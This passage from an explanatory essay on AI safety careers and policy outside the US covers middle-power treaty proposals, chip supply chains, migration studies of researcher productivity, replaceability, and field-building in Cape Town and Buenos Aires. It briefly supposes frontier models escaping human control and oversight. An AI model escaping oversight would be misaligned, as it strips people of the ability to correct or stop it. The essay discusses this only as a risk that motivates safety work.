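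Leicht praises the proposal for being honest about what it would take to stop the superpowers, but thinks no government could be persuaded to sign, because the plan offers no way to back out and a country that defected would gain a lot. One commenter similarly argued that the US could pressure each member separately. If the coalition needed ten particular members, and each had an independent 90% chance of resisting, the chance that all ten would resist would be only about 35%. A supporter replied that the treaty could punish defectors heavily, but acknowledged that it would hold only if the members' leaders were deeply convinced of the danger.

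Leicht also thinks that publicity for the plan would damage AI safety's reputation, both in the US and in the middle powers. Advocates who doubt that the plan can succeed have reason to take this seriously, because the damage would occur even if no country ever signed.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed a rival treaty, led by the US and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). MIRI argues that the treaty could work without every country joining, as long as its members control the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Several smaller countries would matter a great deal to it because of what their companies make.

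### Chips and the machines that make them

Frontier developers need enormous numbers of advanced chips, which no country can make alone. Four smaller economies supply parts of the process that are very hard to replace.

| Economy | What its companies supply | What its government would risk by withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips, which nobody else can match | ASML's sales, the American parts in its machines, and US military support in Europe |
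| Taiwan | Most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's | US help against a Chinese attack |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need | A major export industry and US protection against North Korea |
| Japan | Chemicals, silicon wafers and equipment for several production steps | US military protection, and customers who would look for other suppliers |

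These supplies would run out at different speeds. Without new ASML machines, factories could still use the ones they have, so developers might notice little for a year or more. But if Taiwan stopped shipping chips, Nvidia would have almost nothing to sell within months.

The Netherlands has already used this power against China. It has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines there, and in 2023 it began to restrict some older ones. The restrictions have made it much harder for Chinese companies to produce the best AI chips. But the Dutch government acted under American pressure, so the case doesn't show that a small country could do the same to the US.

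Leicht calls that "economically suicidal", though he thinks a desperate government might try it anyway. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the US could respond by imposing tariffs on unrelated goods or sharing less intelligence with European countries, which would hurt Ukraine too. A threat can also destroy the advantage it relies on. In 2019, Japan tightened its controls on three chipmaking materials that South Korea needed, and Korean companies found other suppliers and developed their own materials.

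The suppliers could instead ask for something in return. Leicht estimates that the EU, Canada, Japan, South Korea and other allies would need about $500 billion over four years and about 3 million advanced chips to build a frontier model of their own. To get the chips, the allies could promise the US a steady supply of chipmaking equipment. He doesn't expect this to happen, partly because each six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. Many people in AI safety would also object to adding another competitor to the race.

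Meanwhile, the US is organising its suppliers itself. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* reports that a declaration signed in November 2026 under the Pax Silica initiative sets up five working groups to protect AI supply chains. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

Very few people can use this route. A Dutch citizen who understands both lithography and AI could greatly help the officials who write export controls in The Hague. A Chilean or a Ghanaian with the same knowledge would have to find work abroad or at a research organisation.

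### Preparing one's own society

Leicht wants people who work on AI safety in middle powers to help their own countries with three problems rather than try to control foreign developers.

**Misuse.** Criminals and terrorists may use AI against rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare. The US government can regulate the models if it gets worried about misuse, but other governments mostly can't, so they have to pay for defences. European countries are rearming anyway, so money for this is easier to find.

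**Economic dependence.** If AI replaces a large share of workers, the US can tax its AI companies and support the people who lost their jobs. A country without such companies would lose the wages and have little to tax. Leicht's main suggestion to 80,000 Hours was that these countries build data centres for AI developers and demand in return guaranteed access to their models, on the same terms as American businesses. He thought a government that could provide a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years would have a good offer.

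Leicht would rather make these deals with companies than with the US government. Government deals easily get caught up in other disputes. In December 2025, for example, American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. A developer with a data centre in Japan would have its own reason to lobby Washington against cutting Japan off. Leicht also favours making it easier for workers to change jobs and screening foreign purchases of important factories, whose owners may not realise how valuable AI will make the factories.

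**National strategy.** Few government advisers outside the US and China take the prospect of very advanced AI seriously, according to Leicht, and ministers who haven't thought about it could make dangerous mistakes. For example, a country that gained a temporary military advantage from AI might attack a neighbour before the advantage disappeared.

Other researchers share some of this agenda. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, which help a country develop and use AI in its own interests. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the US or China alone, but that middle powers can keep some freedom to choose their technology by working together.

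The main objection is that this work would do little to prevent the worst outcomes. Better defences against fraud won't help much if a frontier model escapes human control. Data centres built in exchange for access would also give the developers more computing power, which could speed up the AI race.

Leicht replies that a stable world is more likely to make good decisions about AI than one with mass unemployment and new wars. He also thinks that loss of control usually involves somebody making a foolish decision, which is less likely when several countries have a say. But he admitted in the interview that he can't trace each step from a data centre in Japan to a safer superintelligence. People who care only about preventing human extinction therefore have less reason to follow his proposal than people who also care about poverty and war for their own sake.

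### A reply from Nigeria

Oladimeji, who works on AI policy in Nigeria and with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, agrees with most of Leicht's argument. Oladimeji reports that talk of human extinction sounds abstract and Western to Nigerian officials, but that they respond immediately to the fear that Nigerian workers and data will enrich San Francisco while Nigeria gets only the disruption.

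But Oladimeji thinks people can serve the national interest and reduce global risk at the same time. A Nigerian official who understands how AI systems can escape oversight is better able to protect Nigerians, and will also have something useful to contribute to negotiations at the UN agency.

This argument is convincing for training officials, since the same knowledge serves both purposes, but less so when a government has to choose between them. For instance, a country might want its businesses to have the cheapest capable models, even if anyone can remove the models' safeguards.

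Oladimeji also objects that Leicht writes for countries such as Canada and Britain, which already have working institutions and large enough economies for frontier developers to notice them. Nigeria has about 220 million people and a strong technology industry but almost no representation where people decide how to govern AI. Its most urgent task is to join those discussions before others settle the rules.

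Kenya is the only African member of the testing network. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty, but Schwab and colleagues note that none of them was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the treaty's committee as observers in 2025, after it had adopted the text. Sierra Leone's signature on the Paris Declaration shows that a small African country can take part, but not how much it influenced the wording.

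### A junior researcher in Canada and in Kenya

Suppose a Canadian and a Kenyan have each just finished a master's degree in public policy, know some machine learning, and want to work on AI in their home countries.

**The Canadian** has more employers to choose from. Canada set up its own AI safety institute in 2024, with C$50 million over five years, and has some of the world's best-known AI research centres. It also has Cohere, which trains general-purpose models that are well short of the frontier. Canada can regulate Cohere directly, but it has far less power over OpenAI.

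Canada's general AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. By mid-2026 the country still had no law requiring developers to evaluate their models. A junior researcher could work on what a new bill should require, such as which incidents companies must report and how quickly. If Canada used the same definitions as California or the EU, companies could comply cheaply and would have less reason to oppose the bill.

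The Canadian could also work on diplomacy. Canada belongs to the G7 and the testing network, and it signed the Paris Declaration. In a speech at Davos in January 2026, its prime minister, Mark Carney, called for closer coordination among middle powers, according to the University of Bath's *The UK and Canada*. A researcher at the institute could help design the format in which the declaration's signatories publish their test results. If other governments adopted it, a researcher two or three years out of university would have real influence.

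The biggest obstacle is Canada's dependence on the US, which buys most of its exports. A minister who fears tariffs may reject any rule that American developers dislike. A junior researcher would also rank below several layers of experts, many with international reputations. Junior researchers may therefore have the most influence on technical details that ministers and senior experts don't have time for.

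The Kenyan researcher starts with fewer advantages. Schwab and colleagues scored 20 jurisdictions on economic weight, computing infrastructure, diplomacy and other measures, and Kenya came last, with 3.42 against 8.15 for France. But they found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the sample. Someone who joins Kenya's drafting team now could change what the law says.

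A demanding law might have no effect. Kenya is a small market for a frontier developer, which could ignore the rules or stop offering its latest models there. The researcher could reduce this risk by proposing requirements that take companies little extra work, such as giving Kenya the risk assessment they have already written for the EU. Kenyan officials would then learn about the dangers without needing a large testing team.

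Kenya's seat in the testing network is another opportunity. A Kenyan who can test models in Swahili would bring a skill most other members lack, and might represent the country at an international meeting within a year or two because so few colleagues could go instead. Work on misuse is also urgent. Millions of Kenyans keep and send money by phone, which exposes them to criminals who use AI to imitate a relative's voice. The central bank and the phone companies could introduce extra checks without any AI developer's permission, and neighbouring countries with similar payment systems could copy whatever worked.

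The Kenyan will probably have less job security and a smaller budget than the Canadian, and may depend on foreign donors whose priorities change. A new minister could drop the draft law. Before taking the job, the Kenyan should find out who funds it and whether more than one politician supports the drafting team.

Suppose the Canadian has a 5% chance of improving a rule or standard worth 10 units of good, and the Kenyan has a 30% chance of improving one worth 1.5. Their expected impact is almost the same, at 0.5 and 0.45 units. The Kenyan would have more impact than the Canadian if other African governments copied the law, and much less if companies ignored it. A Nigerian in a similar post would also have a draft law to work on, but Nigeria isn't in the testing network, so helping it join might be one of the most useful things they could do.

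## What migration studies show about place and research output

The Canadian and the Kenyan might both have achieved more abroad. Economists have studied how moving affects scientists, mathematicians and inventors, whose publications and patents are easy to count. These studies provide a rough check on the multiplier for working abroad, which the Taiwanese student guessed was 3 to 10 for the US.

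### Why raw comparisons mislead

People who move differ from people who stay. They may be more talented or more ambitious, and a foreign university or employer has usually picked them from many applicants. Economists call this the selection problem. Suppose that 20 out of 100 graduates would each write four papers a year anywhere, and the other 80 would each write one. If those 20 all move to Boston, each emigrant publishes four times as many papers as each person who stayed, even though moving didn't change anyone's output.

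The problem also affects comparisons between people who stay abroad and people who go home. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked people who earned science and engineering PhDs in the US. In the first five years of their careers, those who stayed published 2.5% more than those who left, and patents cited each of their papers about 10% more often. The authors think this is mostly because better scientists stay, but they can't rule out that working in the US made them better.

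The ideal test would move people at random. When that isn't possible, researchers look for a rule that makes some people move for reasons unrelated to their talent.

### Scientists whose visas sent them home

*How Important Is U.S. Location for Research in Science?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) uses a visa rule of this kind. Foreign students with a Fulbright scholarship, which is funded mainly by the US government, must spend at least two years in their home country before they can return to the US to work. Most other foreign students face no such rule.

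In the 2008 draft of their paper, Kahn and MacGarvie studied 223 Fulbright students who took science or engineering PhDs in the US, mostly in the 1990s. They matched each one with another foreign student from the same department who was free to stay, if possible with the same adviser, and followed everyone's location and publications until 2007. The Fulbright scientists spent 78% of those years outside the US, and their matches spent 33%.

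Many scientists in both groups chose where to live, so the authors used only the difference in location that the visa rule caused. Roughly, they divided the gap in output between the groups by the gap in time abroad. For illustration, if the Fulbright scientists published 0.2 fewer papers a year and spent 45 percentage points more of their time abroad, a full year abroad would reduce output by 0.2 / 0.45 = 0.44 papers. The real model also adjusts for field, gender, department rank and papers written in graduate school.

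The published study found a large loss of output in low-income countries and none in high-income ones. In the 2008 draft, a scientist in a country with the median income published 57% less than a similar scientist in the US. In a country richer than 90% of the others, the loss was 8%, too small to distinguish from zero. These results correspond to an output multiplier of about 2.3 (1 / 0.43) for moving to the US from the median country and about 1.1 from the richer one.

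*The Effects of the Foreign Fulbright Program on Knowledge Creation* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2012) makes a simpler comparison of 244 pairs, ignoring where each person actually lived. The gaps are smaller, as expected, because some Fulbright scientists returned to the US and some of their matches left.

| Income of home country, as a percentile of all countries | Publications compared with matches | Publications as last author | Citations |
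|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 50% fewer | 82% fewer | 86% fewer |
| 50th | 34% fewer | 59% fewer | 64% fewer |
| 75th | 17% fewer | 18% fewer | 21% fewer |
| 90th | 5% fewer | 21% more | 24% more |

None of the differences in the bottom two rows was statistically significant. Mexico, for comparison, was between the 50th and 75th percentiles in 1992.

The last author of a scientific paper usually runs the laboratory and raises the money. In the 2008 draft, scientists abroad were less likely to be last authors even in the richest countries, although the evidence for this was weaker. The share of their papers with an American co-author also fell by 26 percentage points, from an average of 49%. A safety researcher who returns to Norway may therefore publish as much as before but find it harder to build a large team or keep working with colleagues in Berkeley.

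In a published comment, Stephan (2012) pointed out that committees award Fulbright scholarships on merit, not at random. This would make the Fulbright students better than their matches, but some of the best students may refuse a scholarship that forces them to leave. Students who expect to leave may also put less effort into research skills, and professors may invest less in students who bring their own funding. Of the 244 Fulbright scientists, 90 came from Mexico, compared with only 9 of their matches, and none came from China, India, South Korea or Taiwan. Kahn and MacGarvie found that Mexicans differed from other Fulbright scientists on only one of eight measures, but the missing countries are a bigger problem for applying the results to AI.

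The researchers were also cautious about the size of the losses. They had expected their method to shrink the gap between scientists abroad and those in the US, because it removes the effect of talent, but most of the gaps grew. The loss was largest for people whose backgrounds made them likely to stay in the US. Someone who goes home by choice, with a good job waiting, would probably lose less than someone whose visa ran out.

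### Mathematics olympiad medallists

*Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) compared participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by their talent as teenagers. According to the abstract, migrants to the US are "up to six times more productive than migrants to other countries".

That wording is misleading. The discussion paper *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) compares migrants with medallists who stayed in their own country. The figure of six is for invitations to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a great honour in the field. About 0.8% of those who stayed received one, and the chance was 5.2 percentage points higher for migrants to the US.

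The other measure was publications weighted by citations. On this measure, migrants to the US produced about 5.2 times as much as those who stayed (e^1.653), and migrants to countries other than the US and UK produced about 3.2 times as much (e^1.158). Migrants to the US therefore produced only about 1.6 times as much as migrants to those other countries, with a wide margin of error. For a Brazilian choosing between California and Canada, a number like 1.6 is more relevant than six.

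The study covered about 2,200 people who won medals between 1981 and 2000. It compared medallists with the same score, adjusting for their country and the year they competed. The score is a good measure of early talent because it strongly predicts later success in mathematics. But it doesn't measure motivation, and more motivated people may be more likely both to emigrate and to publish.

Two other features of the data probably exaggerate the effect of moving. First, the authors recorded where people worked in 2016 but counted publications over their whole careers. If a mathematician did her best work in Budapest and then got a post at Princeton, that work would count as a migrant's. Second, they found current jobs for only 55% of the medallists and assumed that the rest still lived at home. An emigrant who left mathematics and was hard to trace online could therefore count as an unproductive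 person who stayed.

Part of the gap exists because migrants more often became academics. Among the medallists who became academics, migrants to the US still produced about 3.8 times as much as those who stayed, but migrants to the UK produced no more, according to Agarwal and colleagues' 2021 slides. The same slides cite a study by Clemens of Indian employees of an IT company, where the H-1B lottery decided by chance who could move. Those who won earned about three times as much as those who lost. Differences in talent can't explain that gap, but American wages are higher for the same work, so the higher earnings don't show that the winners got three times as much done.

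Medallists from rich countries seem to have gained about as much from moving as those from developing countries, whereas people from rich countries in the Fulbright studies lost little by going home. Training may explain the difference. Everyone in the Fulbright studies already had an American PhD, while many of the medallists who stayed at home had also trained at home. If the training produces most of the gain, someone from a rich country could get much of it by studying abroad and returning. The other possible explanation is that much of the gap between medallists who moved and those who stayed comes from selection. Either way, 5.2 is better treated as an upper limit than as a best guess.

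An IMF (2021) summary by some of the same authors reports that medallists and other participants born in low-income countries produced 34% fewer mathematics publications and received 56% fewer citations than people from high-income countries with the same score.

### Inventors in clusters

Moving to a hub might make people more productive even if they stay in their own country. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) followed 109,846 inventors in the US. When inventors moved to a city with many others in their field, they produced more and better patents. Comparing the same person before and after a move controls for lasting differences in talent, though people may move just when their careers are taking off.

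Kodak's decline avoids that objection because the cluster changed around people who had not moved. Kodak was the main technology company in Rochester, New York, and it declined sharply between 1996 and 2007. Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019) reports Moretti's estimate that other inventors in the city became 20 to 32% less productive.

Moretti also asked what would happen if every American city had the same number of inventors in each field. Inventors in small clusters would become more productive and those in large clusters less productive. In the 2019 version of his paper, Moretti estimates that the country would produce about 11% fewer patents overall. This effect is much smaller than the student's guess of 3 to 10, although the estimate leaves out everything that differs between countries.

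### Where AI researchers go

Shvadron and colleagues used a language model to classify PhD dissertations by subject and linked graduates to their later papers up to 2024. About 25% of US-trained science and engineering PhDs left the US within 15 years, as did 20 to 30% of those who had worked on AI-related subjects. Around half of recent emigrants from all fields went to Asia and a third to Europe.

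The 15-year figures include only people who graduated by 2009, so the AI numbers come from people who trained long before the current boom. The study also covers only graduates who kept publishing, so it leaves out many who joined companies and stopped publishing.

American companies continued to use the work of scientists who left the US. American owners held about 70% of the patents that cited papers the scientists had written before leaving, and about 50% of those that cited papers written afterwards. The share held in the destination country rose from 2% to 10%. Similarly, a safety researcher who returns from Stanford to Seoul could still influence American developers through published work. But a company can make money from a patented invention, and it may need more persuading to adopt a safety technique that slows its product.

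### What the home country loses and gains

A scientist who returns may publish less but be more useful at home. *Do return requirements increase international knowledge diffusion?* (Kahn and MacGarvie, 2016) compared 249 Fulbright scientists with 249 matched scientists. Researchers in countries with weak science cited the Fulbright scientists' articles more, mainly because the Fulbright scientists were more likely to live there. Fulbright scientists from all countries also cited more research from home than their matches did.

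In 2013 slides, Kahn and MacGarvie reported that among scientists from lower-income countries who had published equally often, those with Fulbrights received 222% more citations from home and 36% fewer from the US. However, citations from home were rare. Across the whole sample, the articles a scientist published in one year drew an average of 0.05 citations a year from the home country and 0.74 from the US. At those averages, the gain at home is about 0.12 citations a year and the loss in the US about 0.27. Returning is therefore better only if a citation at home is worth more than twice as much as an American one, which is plausible if the research helps solve a local problem.

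Returning scientists also help their colleagues. *Return on Returns*, by Fry and Ganguli, studied African researchers who trained in the US under an American AIDS programme. After a trainee came back, scientists in the same field at the trainee's home institution published more. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, reports that these institutions also won more grants and published more policy documents.

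*Brain drain or brain gain?* (Batista, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that the return of one US-trained African scientist raises colleagues' output by 12%. If a scientist's output falls by 57% on returning, and each colleague publishes at that reduced rate, then each colleague's gain is about 5% of what the scientist would have published in the US (0.12 × 0.43). It would take about 11 colleagues to make up for the loss. This estimate combines two very different studies, but it suggests that a returning scientist helps most in a department of reasonable size.

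Batista and colleagues reviewed studies that try to separate cause from correlation and are fairly optimistic about emigration. The chance of a job abroad can persuade people to train, and some of them never leave. When the US offered more visas to Filipino nurses, nine new nurses qualified in the Philippines for each one who left. Better prospects in the US led more Indians to learn computer science, which helped India's IT industry grow. Emigrants can also send knowledge home without returning. Prato (2025) describes a French inventor who moved to the US and gained over 100 new collaborators, about half of them in French laboratories.

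Emigration also causes losses. After a recession in Italy, a large rise in emigration among young, skilled people cut the creation of new companies by about 5%. In eastern Europe, productivity fell when graduates left for richer EU countries, although firms adjusted over time. Batista and colleagues warn that most of the evidence comes from large middle-income countries such as India, Mexico and the Philippines. Small, poor countries have fewer places to train replacements.

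The Philippines could replace the nurses who emigrated because private colleges quickly opened new courses. A country with five people who understand frontier AI can't do that if the person who leaves would have taught the course. Fellowships abroad might still encourage more students to learn about AI safety, but the country benefits only if some of those students find relevant work at home.

### Applying the results to AI safety

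Publications are a poor measure of impact. A researcher who designs one test that every developer adopts could have more impact than one who writes ten safety papers that no developer uses. Stephan made a similar objection to the Fulbright study, arguing that a scientist in a poor country may do more good by spreading knowledge that improves health or farming than by publishing four or five articles in lesser journals.

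Policy work differs from laboratory science even more. Advisers lose more career capital than scientists when they move, so in that respect the scientists' multipliers are too high for them. But anyone can read a scientist's paper, while an adviser can usually influence only one government, and some governments have far more power over AI than others. For an adviser who gets a good job in Washington, the true multiplier could be much higher than in any of these studies. The studies are therefore a reasonable starting point for technical researchers but almost no help to someone choosing between two ministries.

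For technical researchers, the studies support a lower multiplier than the Taiwanese student's 3 to 10. Taiwan is now rich, and the Fulbright results suggest that someone with American training would publish about as much in a rich country as in the US. The student doesn't have that training and wouldn't get it from five years of medicine. A researcher from a poor country has a stronger case for moving, but the Fulbright estimate for the median country implies a multiplier of only about 2.3.

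Much of a place's advantage may come from its resources. Stephan notes that scientists in the US are arguably more productive partly because they have more money for research. This would explain why the Fulbright scientists lost much more in poor countries than in rich ones. For AI safety, the most important resources are often computing power and access to models, and a researcher can get some of both without moving. Anyone with a good internet connection and enough money can rent computing power, and many capable models are free to download.

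The Fulbright data also end in 2007, when working with a distant team was harder than it is now. A researcher in Nairobi who mainly lacks computing power may therefore gain more from a grant to pay for it than from moving to San Francisco. But someone who wants to study unreleased models will probably have to work for a developer or an organisation with special access, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

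## Replaceability, neglected places and building a field at home

The counterfactual impact of a mathematician who takes a job in Boston is the difference between the papers she writes there and the papers the runner-up for the job would have written instead. Economists can count only the papers she writes. Her counterfactual impact depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work equally well if a person did not take the role.

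### Who would have got the job

The person who advised the Taiwanese student against medical school thought a safety nonprofit could easily hire someone similar who already had a work permit, whereas at an AI company the student might displace someone who had never thought about safety. But AI companies get so many applicants that one more safety-minded applicant would only change the pool from, say, 1,000 ordinary applicants and 10 safety-minded ones to 1,000 and 11.

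If the company chose among them at random, the student's application would raise the chance of it hiring someone safety-minded only from 0.99% to 1.09%. Accepting an offer would have a much larger effect, because if the student turned it down, the job would go to an ordinary applicant about 99% of the time. The student should therefore take an offer seriously, provided that a safety-minded person could do something different in the job.

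The student's impact also depends on what the displaced candidate does next. That person may take another AI safety job and displace a third person, who may do the same. If the field has too few jobs for its qualified people, someone eventually has to leave it, and the student has added almost nothing. But if employers have jobs they can't fill, one of the displaced people eventually takes a vacant job, and the field gains one more worker.

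Some AI safety jobs stay empty. 80,000 Hours reports that a job may draw hundreds of applicants, but usually only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and those few tend to get several offers. The best candidate is often much better than the second-best, and organisations may struggle to hire anyone for senior posts. One reason, according to hiring managers interviewed in late 2025, is that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so employers look for people who need little supervision. A beginner is therefore much easier to replace than a researcher who can supervise others.

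Employers are also worse at finding the best candidate than this reasoning implies. MATS (2026) compared its fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not who did well. This may be partly because only admitted applicants received ratings, and their scores varied less than those of the whole pool. Still, a rejection is weak evidence that someone is unsuited to the work.

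### Where the researchers and the money are

The best figures by country are for research articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 by the location of the authors' institutions.

| Country | Articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 48 |
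| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 36 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 38 |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 13 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 40 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 51 |
| Japan | 931 | 2% | 130% | 27 |

India publishes nearly as much as Britain, but other researchers cite its articles about a third as often. Part of the gap may be because Indian output grew so fast that many of the articles are recent and have had less time to be cited.

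The Observatory's definition of AI safety is broad. These shares imply about 56,000 articles worldwide, far more than people working full-time on extreme risks could have written. A country can therefore rank high in the table and still have very few jobs of the kind lamparita asked about.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people were working full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. It doesn't break these totals down by country, but most of the employers have well-known locations. It counts 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the EU's AI Office, 40 each at GovAI and Anthropic, and 10 at the American government's CAISI. Organisations in China have about 45. None of the listed organisations appears to be headquartered in Africa, Latin America, India or Southeast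 Asia.

The Chinese figure is about 4% of the total, while China produces 12% of the articles, so many people are probably missing from the list. A commenter who does technical safety research at a university said that much of this work happens in places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes. Some figures are too high, though. The list has 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but a staff member there thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was about governing very advanced AI.

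Funding is even more concentrated. Coefficient Giving, an American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, probably provides well over half of all charitable money for AI safety. AI safety grantmakers together distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but a Brazilian who mapped AI safety work in Latin America estimated that Coefficient Giving had given roughly $800,000 to build the field in that region. Some governments outside the hubs also fund research. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the research programme of Canada's AI safety institute awarded $2.4 million in 2025.

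### How many people compete for each place

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. In summer 2026 it made offers to about 5.5%. The number of offers has grown, but *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, also from MATS, shows that completed applications rose from 878 to 2,210 within three rounds.

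Programmes far from the hubs can be just as competitive. The Cape Town fellowship run by AI Safety South Africa accepted about 1 in 100 applicants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation. That is a lower acceptance rate than MATS had. However, the fellowship recruited worldwide. People also often apply to several programmes at once, so acceptance rates exaggerate how hard it is to get into at least one.

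Policy fellowships are also crowded. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts a record 74 fellows in 2025. One round of the IAPS policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, according to 80,000 Hours. IAPS was then also advertising a job helping to run the fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied.

### Why so few people work in a place

A place with few AI safety workers may have many good opportunities that nobody has taken, but it may also have few workers because it has no employers, mentors or funders.

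One good opportunity is to build on work from Brazil, where researchers linked to the Federal University of Goiás made a test in English and Portuguese of whether AI models refuse harmful requests aimed at minority groups. They found that a model's refusal rate could change sharply depending on the group targeted. Nobody has built a Spanish test on the same scale, or a hate speech test in any of the region's indigenous languages. A Peruvian student who speaks Quechua could start on one without displacing a researcher in London.

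But the student might have nowhere to go afterwards. Latin America has no university lab devoted to technical AI safety. Much of the region's research comes out of weekend hackathons, so promising projects often stop when the weekend ends.

In East Africa, more people want to study AI safety than there are teachers to take them. The Manifund fundraising appeal *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)* reports over 150 applications for the group's courses in 2025. The group took 40 people, of whom 22 graduated, and said it lacked the volunteers to teach more. A city can therefore be neglected as a place to teach even when learners there compete for places. Suppose it has thirty applicants and one teacher, and each teacher can handle ten students. A second teacher would make room for ten more students, while another applicant would not increase the number taught.

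Before choosing a neglected place, a newcomer should find out who would pay them in the second year and who would notice if their work was bad. If nobody would, they will have to find funders and mentors as well as do the research.

### The case for field-building

Field-building means creating the training, organisations and networks that bring more people into a field. 80,000 Hours considers it one of the most important careers in AI safety, because an hour spent helping others into the field can lead to many hours of work by them. Its main example is BlueDot Impact, whose seven staff run courses on AI safety. More than 7,000 people have taken them, of whom nearly 1,000 now work full-time in the field. If 10% of those workers would not have entered the field without the courses, BlueDot has added nearly 100 careers, or about 14 for each member of staff.

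The 10% is a guess. At 1%, each member of staff has added only about 1.4 careers, which is little better than doing the work themselves. The calculation also assumes that the new people don't displace others. A hundred more applicants for the same jobs would give employers more choice but would not add a hundred workers. This is a particular problem for field-builders in places with no local employers, because their graduates have to compete for jobs abroad.

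There is better evidence that field-builders are in short supply. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 AI safety researchers in 2026 but only around 300 people for other roles. Most participants in Kairos's fellowship for university group organisers have also gone on to research. Someone with the social skills for field-building may therefore be much harder to replace as a field-builder than as a researcher.

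Local field-builders also don't need a visa, know which professors might help, and cost less. A group in Buenos Aires budgets $3,000 a month for a senior organiser. The lowest salary GovAI advertised for a research fellow in Washington would pay for almost four such organisers.

80,000 Hours warns that field-building gives people relatively weak career capital outside AI safety. A ministry or a bank will understand what a published researcher does, but may not know how to judge the experience of someone who organised an AI safety fellowship. Moving from research or policy into field-building is also easier than moving the other way. Field-builders tend to learn a little about many subjects and often get less training from experienced colleagues.

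Inside the field, the same work builds a reputation quickly. Organisers meet many people and can take on a lot of responsibility within a year or two. They have contacts in several countries, so they can move abroad more easily than civil servants can. But they would have trouble if they came to doubt that AI was the right problem to work on.

### Cape Town and Buenos Aires

**AI Safety South Africa** runs courses and research programmes in Cape Town. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* lists an operations team of three people. The organisation had received $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for general costs and $134,000 from Britain's AI Security Institute for research on evaluating models. It had hosted two courses with more than 100 participants each, and its founder had helped at least ten people decide to move into AI safety.

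The three-month fellowship needed about $20,500 per person, nearly half of it for the stipend. At first the organisers had money for only six fellows, which they thought was too few for the fellows to learn much from one another. They wanted 12 to 15 and ended up with ten, from countries including South Africa, Sudan, India, Brazil and the US.

Many of the mentors worked at foreign institutions such as MIT and Google DeepMind, so Cape Town relied on experienced researchers based abroad. The fellowship ended in April 2026, and it is too early to know how many of the ten fellows will stay in the field or in Africa.

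**The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH)** started in 2024 and calls itself the largest AI safety hub in Latin America. According to Manifund's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety Community Grow*, 16 volunteers run it. Over 80 people have taken its courses, and 50 to 80 attend a typical monthly event. BAISH says it was instrumental in getting at least five members, including directors, into full-time AI safety jobs, and it has helped 20 get into outside fellowships and training programmes. The employers it names include Apart Research and 80,000 Hours, so some of the benefit goes to organisations based elsewhere.

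The hub lists four grants totalling about $60,000. It says it could not spend the money received before its latest appeal on salaries, so its directors paid a part-time operations manager and several community managers with their own donations. Its volunteers have limited time and little seniority, and it can't attract experienced full-time staff without money to pay them.

A related scholarship had more money. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025) records a $77,000 grant for the six-month programme, which pairs students with established researchers at the University of Buenos Aires. According to BAISH, the students work 20 hours a week for $600 a month. Six took part in the first round, and the second has places for 15.

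Both organisations publish these results while asking for donations, and neither can show what its members would have done without it. The numbers are large for such small budgets, but an early hub may attract people who were already looking for a way into the field.

Other local programmes have closed, including a fellowship at a university in Mexico City and Condor Camp, the Brazilian project for talented students. Before closing, Condor Camp held a camp in South Africa in November 2024 with 24 participants. Manifund reports that a third of them applied for entry-level programmes and passed the first screening, but only 8% reached the later stages. Some participants also founded the first AI safety groups at two South African universities. After the camp, fewer participants saw a lack of knowledge as a barrier to an AI safety career, but the number who worried about funding rose from five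 to ten.

Dependence on a few foreign funders makes such closures more likely. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, effective altruism groups across Latin America had to cancel outreach. Foreign money can also make local universities and ministries suspect that a group serves someone else's agenda. Even a small grant from a local university gives a field-builder some protection against both problems.

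### Should a beginner do this?

Someone who has just finished an introductory course is poorly placed to start a field. They may give bad career advice or make AI safety look amateurish to the few local experts whose help they need. 80,000 Hours notes that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives.

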